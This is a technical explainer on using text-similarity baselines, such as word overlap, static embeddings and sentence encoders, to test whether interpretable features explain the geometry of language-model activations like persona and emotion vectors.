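# Text-similarity baselines for testing whether interpretable features explain neural representation geometry

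## What is being explained and what the baseline controls for

A text-similarity baseline uses only the similarity between the text of concepts' names or descriptions to predict how a neural network arranges those concepts. Language model researchers often report that a list of interpretable features, such as human ratings of warmth, explains why a network represents two concepts as close together. But concepts with similar descriptions tend to be close together anyway. The baseline controls for this, so researchers can measure how much the features predict beyond the text. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they explain recordings of how small regions of the brain respond.

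### Activations, coordinates and distances

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of several thousand numbers, called its activation. A single activation reflects many things, including the topic, the grammar, and the preceding words. To isolate one concept, researchers average the activations from many texts that share the concept but differ in other respects.

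*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this for characters that a chat model can play. The researchers used a language model to help draw up 275 roles, including *consultant*, *gamer*, *ghost* and *hive*. Each role had five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), and the chat model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. A second language model graded how fully each response expressed the role, and the researchers dropped the responses that failed. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens of the remaining responses, separating responses that fully adopted the role from those that only partly did. One role can therefore have two vectors, which complicates setting some concepts aside for testing.

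*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) writes the same recipe as a formula. For a role $p$ with a set $Q_p$ of responses, the role vector is

$$v_p = \frac{1}{|Q_p|}\sum_{q \in Q_p} \text{pool}(h_{p,q}),$$

where $h_{p,q}$ holds the activations for one response and "pool" reduces them to a single vector, here by averaging over tokens. The next step subtracts the mean over all roles:

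$$x_p = v_p - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p' \in P} v_{p'}.$$

The subtraction removes whatever the roles have in common, such as the fact that every response answers a question. It leaves the difference between each role and the average role.

These vectors still have thousands of entries, but principal component analysis can describe them with fewer numbers. The first principal component is the direction $u_1$ along which the centred vectors vary most, the second is the direction perpendicular to the first along which they vary most, and so on. A concept's coordinate on component $k$ is its projection $u_k \cdot x_p$. The sign of each component is arbitrary, since flipping its direction doesn't change how the vectors are arranged.

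Lu and colleagues needed only 4 of 448 components to cover 70% of the variance in the role vectors of Gemma 2 27B, 8 of 463 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 of 377 in Llama 3.3 70B. If the variance were spread evenly, 4 of 448 components would cover less than 1%. The leading component is very similar across the three models, with role loadings that correlate above 0.92 for every pair. Characters such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* are at one end of it, and roles close to the model's default assistant persona, such as *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant*, are at the other.

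The first explanations of this geometry were informal. Lu and colleagues named the components by reading which roles fell at each end. For the second component in Qwen and Llama, they suggest a contrast between collective beings (*swarm*, *hive*) and individuals (*teenager*, *amateur*). They put question marks after their labels for the third component, and they say that a more rigorous account would need steering experiments and quantitative evaluation. Interpretable features offer one way to do the quantitative evaluation. If scores for "collective" and "individual" predict the positions of roles that were not used in the fitting, that supports the label in a way that reading a list of roles cannot.

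Coordinates are one way to describe the arrangement, and pairwise similarities are another. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed it for every pair among 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built each vector from 1,200 short stories about characters who feel that emotion, and subtracted the mean. The vectors for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, and those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions.

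A table of pairwise similarities lets us compare systems that share no units. We cannot match the 3,584 numbers of one network's activation to the roughly 100,000 measurement points (voxels) of a brain scan, but both systems yield a square table with one cell for each pair of concepts. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two tables. *Establishing the cognitive signature of human brain networks* calls this a second-order correlation, because it correlates one set of similarities or distances with another. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* uses the analogy of maps of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, whose layouts could be similar even though the cities differ enormously in area.

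RSA summarizes in one number how well a feature set matches the whole arrangement. Predicting individual coordinates is more useful for locating a failure, since the features may predict the first component well and the fourth not at all.

### Interpretable features and text encoders

An interpretable feature set scores every concept on each of a list of readable variables. The scores usually come from people, a language model's answers to questions, or a sparse autoencoder.

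Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used human ratings of 360 words on 32 scales, each measuring a feature such as a word's position between *soft* and *hard*. They found that the ratings correlate highly with the words' projections onto corresponding axes inside the models.

Ratings are slow to collect, and a language model can fill in a table of answers much faster. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 674 yes/no questions about a passage, such as "Does the input mention time?", and had smaller models answer them. Each passage becomes a readable row of ones for yes and zeros for no. The method depends on the answers being right, which Benara and colleagues list as a limitation.

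A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of questions in advance. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation $x$, the SAE computes a longer vector and then a reconstruction:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

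Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and also penalises $a$ for having many active entries. As a result, single entries of $a$, called latents, tend to respond to one recognisable thing. After training, Jiang and colleagues label a latent by showing a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and asking what the activating phrases have in common. Their example is a latent labelled "mentions of dogs". A document's score on a latent is the latent's highest value over the document's tokens. The SAE they used has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 have labels.

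A text encoder also turns a word or passage into a vector, but the vector's individual entries have no readable meaning. The encoder is trained to give texts with close meanings a high cosine similarity. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a high score may reflect shared meaning, relatedness, paraphrase, relevance or merely overlapping words. This makes an encoder a poor explanation of neural geometry but a useful control. If its similarities place *ghost* near *wraith* as accurately as a list of fifty psychological traits does, the list's accuracy alone does not show that those traits explain the geometry.

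### Three predictors and one score

A claim that interpretable features explain the geometry of a concept set involves three predictors of the same coordinate, for example each role's position on the first principal component. The first uses only the interpretable features. The second uses only text similarity, so it predicts the coordinate of *wraith* from the coordinates of roles with similar names or descriptions. The third uses both.

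Comparing the features alone with the text alone does not answer the main question of whether the features explain anything beyond the text. Benara and colleagues tested their questions on functional MRI recordings of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. Predictions from the questions reached an average correlation of 0.116 with the recorded responses. That was 26% better than an older interpretable feature set, 5% better than BERT, a language model whose vectors carry no labels, and 7% worse than the best of the larger LLaMA models. The result supports their point that a readable model can compete with an opaque one. It does not show whether the questions capture anything that BERT's vectors miss, because two predictors with nearly equal scores may contain the same information or quite different information. Finding out requires the combined predictor,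 whose score minus the score of text alone is the added R².

All three need scoring on concepts that played no part in the fitting. The reason is plain from the sizes involved. With 377 role vectors and 61,521 labelled latents, a linear regression can generally reproduce every coordinate exactly, whatever the latents mean. Held-out R² avoids this by fitting on some concepts and predicting others:

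$$R^2_{\text{held-out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the true coordinate of a test concept, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted coordinate, and $\bar{y}_{\text{train}}$ is the average coordinate of the concepts used in fitting. The numerator is the predictor's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error of always predicting the average. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the average. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) stresses that the scale has no lower limit, unlike R² computed on the data used for fitting. Negative scores, which mean the predictor does worse than the average, are common when there are few concepts and many features.

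Held-out R² can also differ from the squared correlation between predicted and true values. Suppose three test concepts have coordinates −1, 0 and 1, the training average is 0, and the predictions are −2, 0 and 2. The correlation is perfect, but the squared errors add up to 2, the same as for the constant guess, so held-out R² is 0. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) explains that R² equals the squared correlation in ordinary least squares only because the fitted values are uncorrelated with the errors on the training data. The equality no longer holds when the model predicts a new case or when the fit includes a ridge penalty (a term that shrinks the coefficients). A published correlation of 0.7 therefore does not show that the features explain 49% of the variance in new concepts.

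### Why beating chance is not enough

Many studies compare their result with chance. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) did this carefully in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. For 385 trait scales, such as *cowardly* to *brave*, they built one table of relations between traits from millions of human ratings of fictional characters and another from the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The tables correlate at 0.765. To estimate chance, they shuffled the order of the traits in one table 10,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time. The shuffled correlations centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, so the real one is more than 200 standard deviations away.

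Shuffling removes any connection between a trait's name and its vector, so *warm* is as likely to lie near *cruel* as near *kind*. Beating this baseline shows only that the activations are related to what the words mean, which few people doubted. A text encoder would very probably beat it too, as would almost any feature list that even loosely reflects meaning.

Geng and colleagues worried that near-synonyms might inflate the agreement, so they grouped traits whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more in either direction and removed all pairs within a group. About 79% of the pairs remained, and the correlation fell only to 0.708. The check rules out an effect that comes mostly from synonyms, but it leaves the graded similarity among the remaining pairs, which is what a text encoder measures.

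The emotion vectors show how much the choice of comparison matters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their first principal component correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and their second at 0.66 with arousal (how intense it is), over the 45 emotion words that appear in both datasets. This did not surprise them, and they expected that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words, might recover similar structure. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B and added a lexical comparison with the static token embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens have before any layer combines them with their context.

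| Human rating | Correlation at layer 31 | Correlation in static token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Arousal | 0.67 | 0.18 |

With 45 words, a correlation of about 0.3 passes the conventional 5% test, and the layer 31 values for valence and arousal are both far above that. But the static embeddings also pass the test for valence, before the network processes any context, while they fail it for arousal. So a good part of the valence result could be obtained from the vocabulary, but most of the arousal result could not. The arousal result still calls for caution, because Hollowell does not count it as replicated: the alignment appears only in late layers and with the full set of 171 emotions. Static embeddings are also a weak control, since a modern text encoder processes whole descriptions and might reduce the gap.

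The researcher first chooses the baseline text, which may be the concept names alone, written descriptions or the stories that produced the activations, and an encoder to embed it. They then fit a text-only predictor and score it on held-out concepts, preferably before seeing any results for the features, so that nobody can weaken the baseline to make the features look better. Next, they test the features alone and the features combined with text on the same held-out concepts. If adding the features improves prediction, further controls test whether random or scrambled features would help as much, and how much of the geometry is predictable given the noise. Finally, the researcher interprets the results in light of the claim being tested, since text similarity is a nuisance for some claims and part of the explanation for others.

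## Why text similarity predicts activation coordinates

Text similarity predicts where a network places concepts for four reasons. First, the network and the text encoder both learned from patterns in which words occur in similar contexts. Second, the leading components mostly separate broad groups of meaning, which any decent encoder also separates. Third, concepts with similar meanings tend to have similar coordinates, so a concept's neighbours are a good guide to its position. Fourth, an encoder's hundreds of dimensions already capture many of the features that researchers name. Interpretable features can improve on text similarity only where these mechanisms fall short.

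### A common source in word co-occurrence

The simplest models of word meaning, such as word2vec, give each word one vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that words $i$ and $j$ share a short window of text and $P_i$ for the frequency of word $i$. They then compare each pair's co-occurrence with chance:

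$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The table's entry for two words is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts and about 0.67 if they appear together twice as often. After training, the coordinate of word $i$ on component $k$ is $\phi_k(i)\sqrt{|\lambda_k|}$, where $\phi_k$ is the table's $k$-th leading eigenvector and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue. So the principal components of the word vectors are the strongest patterns of co-occurrence in the training text.

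*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives a similar result for language models, which learn by predicting the next word. It uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, with a 1 wherever the word follows that context in the training data. It subtracts each column's average and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the table into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. In this analysis, training drives the word and context vectors towards these patterns, so two contexts end up close together if the same words can follow both. The proof treats every context vector as a free parameter, although a real network has to compute it from the words. It also assumes at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, which large language models don't have.

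Limited space turns out to matter a great deal. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders on Wikipedia text, recording only which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in each stretch of 20 consecutive records. The autoencoder squeezes these 10,000 zeros and ones into $m$ numbers and reconstructs each word's presence $f_i$ as

$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big),$$

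where $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, $b_i$ is a constant and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum in the middle is interference from the other words that are present. Earlier work treated interference as noise for the network to suppress. Prieto and colleagues show that it can help: if *December* and *Christmas* have aligned vectors, the presence of *December* raises the reconstruction of *Christmas*, which is usually right. The model saves space by placing words that occur together close together.

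With $m = 200$, the word vectors formed clear clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at $m = 800$ but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a smaller synthetic test with 12 features, a model with 12 dimensions gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, and the similarity structure vanished. Text similarity should therefore predict geometry best in networks with too few dimensions to give every feature a perpendicular direction. This probably includes language models, which have thousands of dimensions but represent far more concepts.

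The account based on shared next words is incomplete for long contexts, though. A context of several hundred words almost never appears twice, so it has only one next word in the training data. In this case, neural collapse theory predicts that contexts with the same next word merge and that contexts with different next words end up equally far apart. Contexts leading to *cake* would be as far from those leading to *cookie* as from those leading to *tax*.

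*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examined this puzzle with small transformers and three artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input combines an identity number, a shade such as dark red and a shape variant such as small circle. The correct answer to that example is a single token for "red circle". There are 800 inputs and eight answers. Red circles and red squares share a colour, but their answers are unrelated tokens. Even so, early in training the similarities between representations closely followed the number of shared attributes, with a correlation near 1 for some models. By epoch 10,000 the equal spacing had largely replaced this structure. The other two languages, one with sentence templates and one with nested phrases, gave the same early rise in correlation, although narrow models kept much of the nested language's semantic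 structure to the end of training.

A simpler model without attention, which only adds up word vectors and normalises the sum, behaves the same way. Under assumptions about the starting weights, Zhao and colleagues prove that the first training step moves the similarities towards the shared attributes, and that any global minimum has the equal spacing. The early phase occurs because *dark red* and *light red* appear with the same set of answers, so training pushes their vectors in similar directions, and the contexts that contain them move together. Geometry can thus come from similarity between the inputs, which is what a text encoder measures. It is uncertain how far this carries over to real models, because the toy models were trained on the same examples thousands of times, while language models are trained on most text about once. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether language models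 remain in the semantic phase.

The common cause doesn't depend on particular sentences. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the months still formed a ring at moderate embedding dimensions. They explain this with a latent variable, the time of year, which affects how often many words occur together. The months keep their order because of how often they occur with those other words. An encoder trained on different text should therefore recover much of the same arrangement, as long as that text reflects the same regularities.

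### Leading components separate broad groups

Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrate their result with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The largest pattern in the table separates plants (*apple*, *tulip*) from animals (*dog*, *shark*). The next separates mammals from other animals such as *trout* and *eagle*. They also show that training picks up larger patterns faster in a version of the model with squared error. Broad divisions therefore account for the most variance and appear first.

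This makes the leading components easy to predict. Suppose a component places one group of concepts around +1 and an equally large group around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 inside each group. Knowing only a concept's group gives an R² of 0.8, since the variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 0.25. An encoder can reach that score without any information about how *dog* differs from *eagle*. The leading component of the role vectors, which runs from *ghost* to *reviewer*, looks like this kind of division. A feature such as "fantastical" would predict it well, and the similarity of the role descriptions very probably would too.

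Human judgements of words also vary along a few broad dimensions. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as *soft* to *hard*, and have found that three dimensions summarise dozens of these scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same structure in embedding matrices, the tables of static token embeddings. For 301 words that Americans had rated on 28 scales, they computed each word's position on 28 corresponding directions in the matrices of three Gemma 3 models, then ran a principal component analysis on the positions.

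Three components captured 40% to 55% of the variance. If the 28 directions had been unrelated, three components would have captured about 11%. The pattern of correlations among the scales was also similar to the human one. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the two correlation tables correlated at 0.82 over the survey words and 0.73 over the model's whole vocabulary. The components matched less closely. The first was clearly evaluation and the third roughly activity, but the second ran from *plain* and *slow* to *spicy* and *fiery*, which Kozlowski and colleagues call vibrancy rather than potency. Llama and Qwen models gave similar but moderately weaker results.

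The finding means that a list of 28 features can behave much like a list of three, although about half the variance on the 28 scales lies outside the three components. If an encoder captures how good, vivid and active a concept is, it already captures a large part of the information in the list. Features have more room to improve on text in the later components, or in the differences between members of the same broad group. The finding concerns positions on scales that psychologists chose, so it doesn't mean that a whole embedding matrix has only three dimensions of meaning.

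### Coordinates vary smoothly with meaning

The eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table also explain why a concept's neighbours predict its coordinate. By definition, an eigenvector satisfies

$$\phi_k(i) = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\sum_j M_{ij}\,\phi_k(j).$$

A word's position on component $k$ is thus a sum of all words' positions, weighted by its co-occurrences with them. Two words with similar rows in the table must have similar positions, because their values of $\phi_k$ differ by at most the distance between the rows divided by $\lambda_k$. This bound is tightest for the leading components, which have the largest $\lambda_k$.

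For concepts that lie along a scale or around a cycle, Karkada and colleagues work out the exact shape of the representations. They assume that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two concepts, so that March and May are related in the same way as July and September. This is roughly true of months in real text. For evenly spaced points on a ring, each row of the co-occurrence table is then a shifted copy of the first, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. The first two components go through one cycle per year, the next two go through two cycles, and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that these curves closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a language model. Their predictions also match large text-embedding models.

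We can use these waves to calculate how well neighbouring months predict a month's coordinate. Suppose we hide one month's coordinate and predict it by averaging the coordinates of the months before and after. On a component with $n$ cycles per year, adjacent months are $30n$ degrees apart, so the prediction equals the true value multiplied by $\cos(30n°)$. If we take the average coordinate as zero, held-out R² is $1 - (1 - \cos(30n°))^2$.

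| Cycles per year | Prediction as a multiple of the true value | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.25 |

The same baseline predicts the slowest components almost perfectly but does worse than no prediction on fast ones. It can still do well overall because the slow components carry most of the variance. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, Karkada and colleagues find that the variance of the components with $n$ cycles is proportional to $1/(1 + \sigma^2\pi^2n^2)$ in the limit of many concepts, where $\sigma$ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off on a ring of circumference 2. With $\sigma = 1$, the components with two cycles have 27% of the variance of those with one, and the components with three have 12%.

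Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reach a more general result without assuming even spacing or any particular statistics. They describe a feature as a set of values with a distance $d$ between them, such as years with the number of years between them. They then make two assumptions: that each value corresponds continuously to one unit vector $\phi(z)$, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance. For unit vectors, the squared distance in representation space is

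$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2\,g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2,$$

because $g(0) = 1$. Each small step along the feature therefore has a length in the representation equal to $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times its length in the feature. Adding up small steps gives the theorem: distances measured along the curve of representations are proportional to distances along the feature, however much the curve bends.

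Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For dates, distances along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distances in the calendar. For years, the order was almost perfect (a rank correlation above 0.99), but distances did not match because recent years were further apart. The fit improved to 0.99 when they replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. They chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so this fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. For colours, the support was weak. In most of these tests, simple distances fitted only after projection to a few dimensions.

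For dates, cosine similarity tracked calendar distance only when the dates were close together. This is consistent with the theory, which only requires the relation to hold locally. It suggests that a text-similarity baseline gets most of its usable information from the closest concepts, and that the difference between a similarity of 0.2 and one of 0.1 may add little.

Some smooth arrangements come from the training task rather than from text statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say where one American city lies relative to another, for example north-west, using 1,000 cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no cities occurred together more than others. The network still developed a map, from which linear probes predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. Removing the directions that carry the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 22%.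 The network learned the coordinates because the task required them. Similarly, networks trained to add numbers on a clock face develop circles. Text similarity might still predict a map of cities, since places near each other also occur together in text, but there is no particular reason to expect it to predict a circle that a network developed for arithmetic. Components like that circle would be a good place to look for features that improve on the baseline.

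### Encoders already carry many of the named features

Even if nearest neighbours alone predict a coordinate poorly, the encoder's full vector may contain the feature that determines it. Kozlowski and colleagues found their 28 directions with nothing more than antonyms. For the scale from *kind* to *cruel*, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged:

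$$d_f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\|a_j^+ - a_j^-\|}.$$

A word's score on the feature is the cosine similarity between its vector and $d_f$. Across the 28 scales, these scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, although the method used no ratings to find the directions. Directions fitted to ratings by regression would be less constrained and would probably do better. These vectors are a language model's input embeddings, but there is little reason to expect lower correlations from an encoder designed to represent meaning.

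The consequence for the comparison is a matter of linear algebra. Let $e_i$ be the encoder's vector for concept $i$ and $s_i$ its scores on the interpretable features, and suppose that $s_i = Ae_i + r_i$, where the matrix $A$ reads the features from the vector and $r_i$ is what it misses. A linear predictor that gives the features weights $\beta$ then becomes

$$\beta \cdot s_i = (A^{\top}\beta)\cdot e_i + \beta \cdot r_i.$$

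The first term is a linear predictor on the text vector, so the features can normally add only what is in $r_i$. But if there are too few concepts to accurately estimate the weights on several hundred dimensions, a short feature list may improve the prediction simply because it points to the right directions.

An encoder can also represent a quantity such as the year across several dimensions, without a dedicated "year" dimension. Karkada and colleagues show that linear probes can recover the year from the waves in word embeddings, and each faster wave the probes include makes the estimate more precise.

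Features also overlap, so an encoder that captures one partly captures others. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the vectors for words such as *winter* along one scale, such as *ugly* to *beautiful*, and then asked the model about a different scale, such as *cruel* to *kind*. The side effect grew with the cosine similarity between the two directions, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model. Removing the correlations between dimensions with a whitening transformation lowered the scores' average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. The overlap seems to be part of what these words mean, so it is hard to treat text similarity as a competing explanation to the features it contains.

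### How much of the emotion geometry is in the vocabulary

Hollowell's replication of the emotion vectors on Gemma 2 27B also measures how much co-occurring words alone can explain. It used the base version of the model, which had not been trained as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones with the original prompt, 12 for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. None of those 300 used the emotion's name.

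Gemma then processed the stories, and Hollowell built the vectors as Sofroniew and colleagues had done, averaging each story's activations from the 50th token onward. To remove variation unrelated to emotion, Hollowell also projected out of the vectors the principal components that cover half the variance in 500 neutral dialogues. The main analysis used layer 31 of 46, about two-thirds of the way through the network, as in the original study.

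The overall geometry closely matched Claude's. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in the original, and the second explained 13.4%, compared with about 14%. Outside Claude's fiction, emotion vectors that were more similar also tended to be active on the same tokens. Across all 14,535 pairs, cosine similarity correlated at 0.907 with this shared activity on 723 documents from public text collections. Hollowell selected these documents because they activated the vectors most strongly, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary text.

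The baseline repeats the procedure without running any of the model's layers. Hollowell looked up the static embedding of every token in the same stories and applied the same averaging, subtraction and cleaning to these vectors. The average depends only on which tokens a story contains and how often, not on their order or context. Since the stories avoid the emotions' names, the average doesn't include the embeddings of those names.

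| Measure | Embedding table, no layers | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Match with layer 31 in pairwise similarities (RSA) | 0.882 | 1 |
| Variance on the first and second components | 23.1%, 14.5% | 26.7%, 13.4% |
| Similarity of *afraid* and *scared* | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Similarity of *joyful* and *happy* | 0.916 | 0.977 |

The vocabulary of the stories reproduces most of the arrangement. Hollowell's RSA uses the cosine similarity of the two tables, but a Pearson correlation gave almost identical values for comparisons between layers. If that also holds here, the word counts account for roughly 78% of the variance in the pairwise similarities at layer 31 (the square of 0.882). The first 12 layers average 0.887, barely higher than the word counts. The match rises sharply only at layers 22 to 26, and it reaches 0.999 in layers 27 to 34.

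Arousal is the one signal that is strong at layer 31 and nearly absent from the embedding table (a correlation of 0.668 with human ratings, against 0.179). The approximate 95% interval for the lower figure runs from −0.12 to 0.45, and Hollowell's interval for layer 31 runs from 0.48 to 0.80, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which words had ratings. The second component has almost the same share of the variance in both cases but orders emotions by intensity only at layer 31, so the variance split alone is little guide to what a component represents. RSA can still be 0.882 despite this difference, because a component with 13% of the variance has little influence on a score that covers the whole arrangement.

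Hollowell's evidence supports the claim that the layers turn arousal into a leading axis, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the network has to build arousal for itself. The baseline tests only whether the second component lines up with arousal, and information about arousal could be spread over other directions in the table. Hollowell cites earlier work that recovered human ratings of affect from static word vectors, and work by Hollis and Westbury (2016) in which valence, but not arousal, appeared among the leading components of such vectors. In Gemma's layers 0 to 26, too, arousal lines up better with the first or third component than with the second.

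The arousal axis is somewhat unstable even at layer 31, because the second and third components have similar variance (13.4% and 11.6%) and a small change in the data can rotate one into the other. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal was no longer on the second component in two of every three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The second and third components combined correlate with arousal at 0.75, so a researcher who wants to explain arousal would do better to predict both.

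Arousal is a promising target for interpretable features, since word counts from the stories don't predict the axis. A text encoder is a stronger control, and running one on the same 205,200 stories would show whether text similarity predicts arousal even though word counts don't.

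## Choosing the text and the encoder

The strength of a text-similarity baseline depends on the text and the encoder, and weak choices make almost any feature list look valuable. The static token embeddings of Hollowell's emotion stories reproduce most of the geometry apart from arousal, but the letters in the emotions' names would probably reproduce almost none of it. No single choice suits every claim, so it is best to run several baselines, ordered roughly from weak to strong.

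| Baseline | Information it uses | What a gain over it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Which words two texts share | The features capture more than repeated wording |
| Static word vectors, such as FastText | Which words occur in similar surroundings in a large body of text | The features capture more than general word association |
| The studied network's embedding table | The network's own token vectors, before any layer | The features capture something the layers add |
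| Modern sentence encoder on the bare name | The usual meaning of the name | The features capture more than what the name normally means |
| Same encoder on a definition | The intended sense and its main characteristics | The features capture more than a short statement of the meaning |
| Same encoder on the full text the network processed | The content of the prompts, responses or stories | The features capture how the network arranges this content, beyond its overall similarity |
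| Average geometry of other language models | Whatever other networks compute from the same input | The features capture something particular to this network |

The last column applies only if each method works well. If an encoder confuses two senses of a word, the features may outperform it only because they distinguish those senses.

### From word overlap to full texts

To measure word overlap, we represent each text by its word counts and take the cosine similarity. Common words such as *the* dominate raw counts, so researchers multiply each count by a weight that is larger for rarer words. *Evaluation of Unsupervised Compositional Representations* (2018) gives the usual weight for a word that appears in $n_t$ of $N$ texts:

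$$\text{idf}_t = \log\frac{N}{1 + n_t}.$$

Among 100 role descriptions, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of about −0.01, and a word that appears in four gets 3.0. Word overlap can't detect similarity between bare names such as *ghost* and *wraith*, which have no words in common. It is most useful when a language model has rated features from long responses, because a few telltale words may determine the ratings.

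Like word2vec, FastText produces static vectors, but it also learns from fragments of each word. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) cites work by Grand and colleagues, who recovered human judgements of size, danger and wetness from directions in word vectors. A feature such as "dangerous" may therefore add little to FastText if the predictor can use the whole vector.

The studied network's own embedding table comes from the same training data as the geometry, so if features outperform it, the gain can't be due to a difference in training text, as it could be with FastText. The table's weakness is that the tokenizer may split a rare name such as *leviathan* into fragments, and the average of their vectors may mean little.

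*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) explains that sentence encoders weight each token in relation to the others, so context can determine which sense of a word applies. A definition provides context that a bare name lacks. If the definitions all have the same length and format, differences in style won't affect the similarities.

For the full text, the simplest method is to process the encoder's vectors in the same way as the activations. With the 275 roles of Lu and colleagues, this means embedding up to 1,200 responses per role, averaging the vectors for each role and subtracting the mean over roles. A modern encoder can embed these short texts, up to 330,000 in total, with little compute compared with generating them. The researcher should drop the same responses as the original filter, since otherwise the baseline and the activations would come from different sets of responses.

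### Equal information

The baseline should use all the text that influenced the geometry or the feature scores. Otherwise, the features may improve prediction only because they come from richer text.

For role vectors, this can involve a lot of text. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* averages over only the response's tokens, but each of those tokens also carries information from the system prompt and question before it. A baseline that encodes only the word *gamer* uses none of this text. Suppose the chat model plays gamers as sarcastic, and a second language model rates each role's sarcasm from the responses. The ratings would then predict the geometry better than the role names do, but an encoder given the responses might do so too. Sparse autoencoder features computed from the responses need the same control.

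There is some evidence that extra context makes a text baseline stronger. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) compared text embeddings, with and without the surrounding context, to a separate representation called schema space. In both conditions, the embeddings with context matched the pairwise similarities in schema space significantly better. Training text can matter too. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, an unreviewed project log, concludes that the geometry of 100 sets of weights, each trained on one personality trait, was "no better than embedding the training text".

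The rule is harder to apply when raters see only the names, because they draw on what they already know. Someone who rates *leviathan* for size knows that it is a sea monster, and a language model that answers a question about it also has this information. A definition puts part of this knowledge into the text, so it makes a fairer baseline than the name. The writer of the definitions should not see the feature list, because definitions that answer the feature questions one by one would make the baseline duplicate the features.

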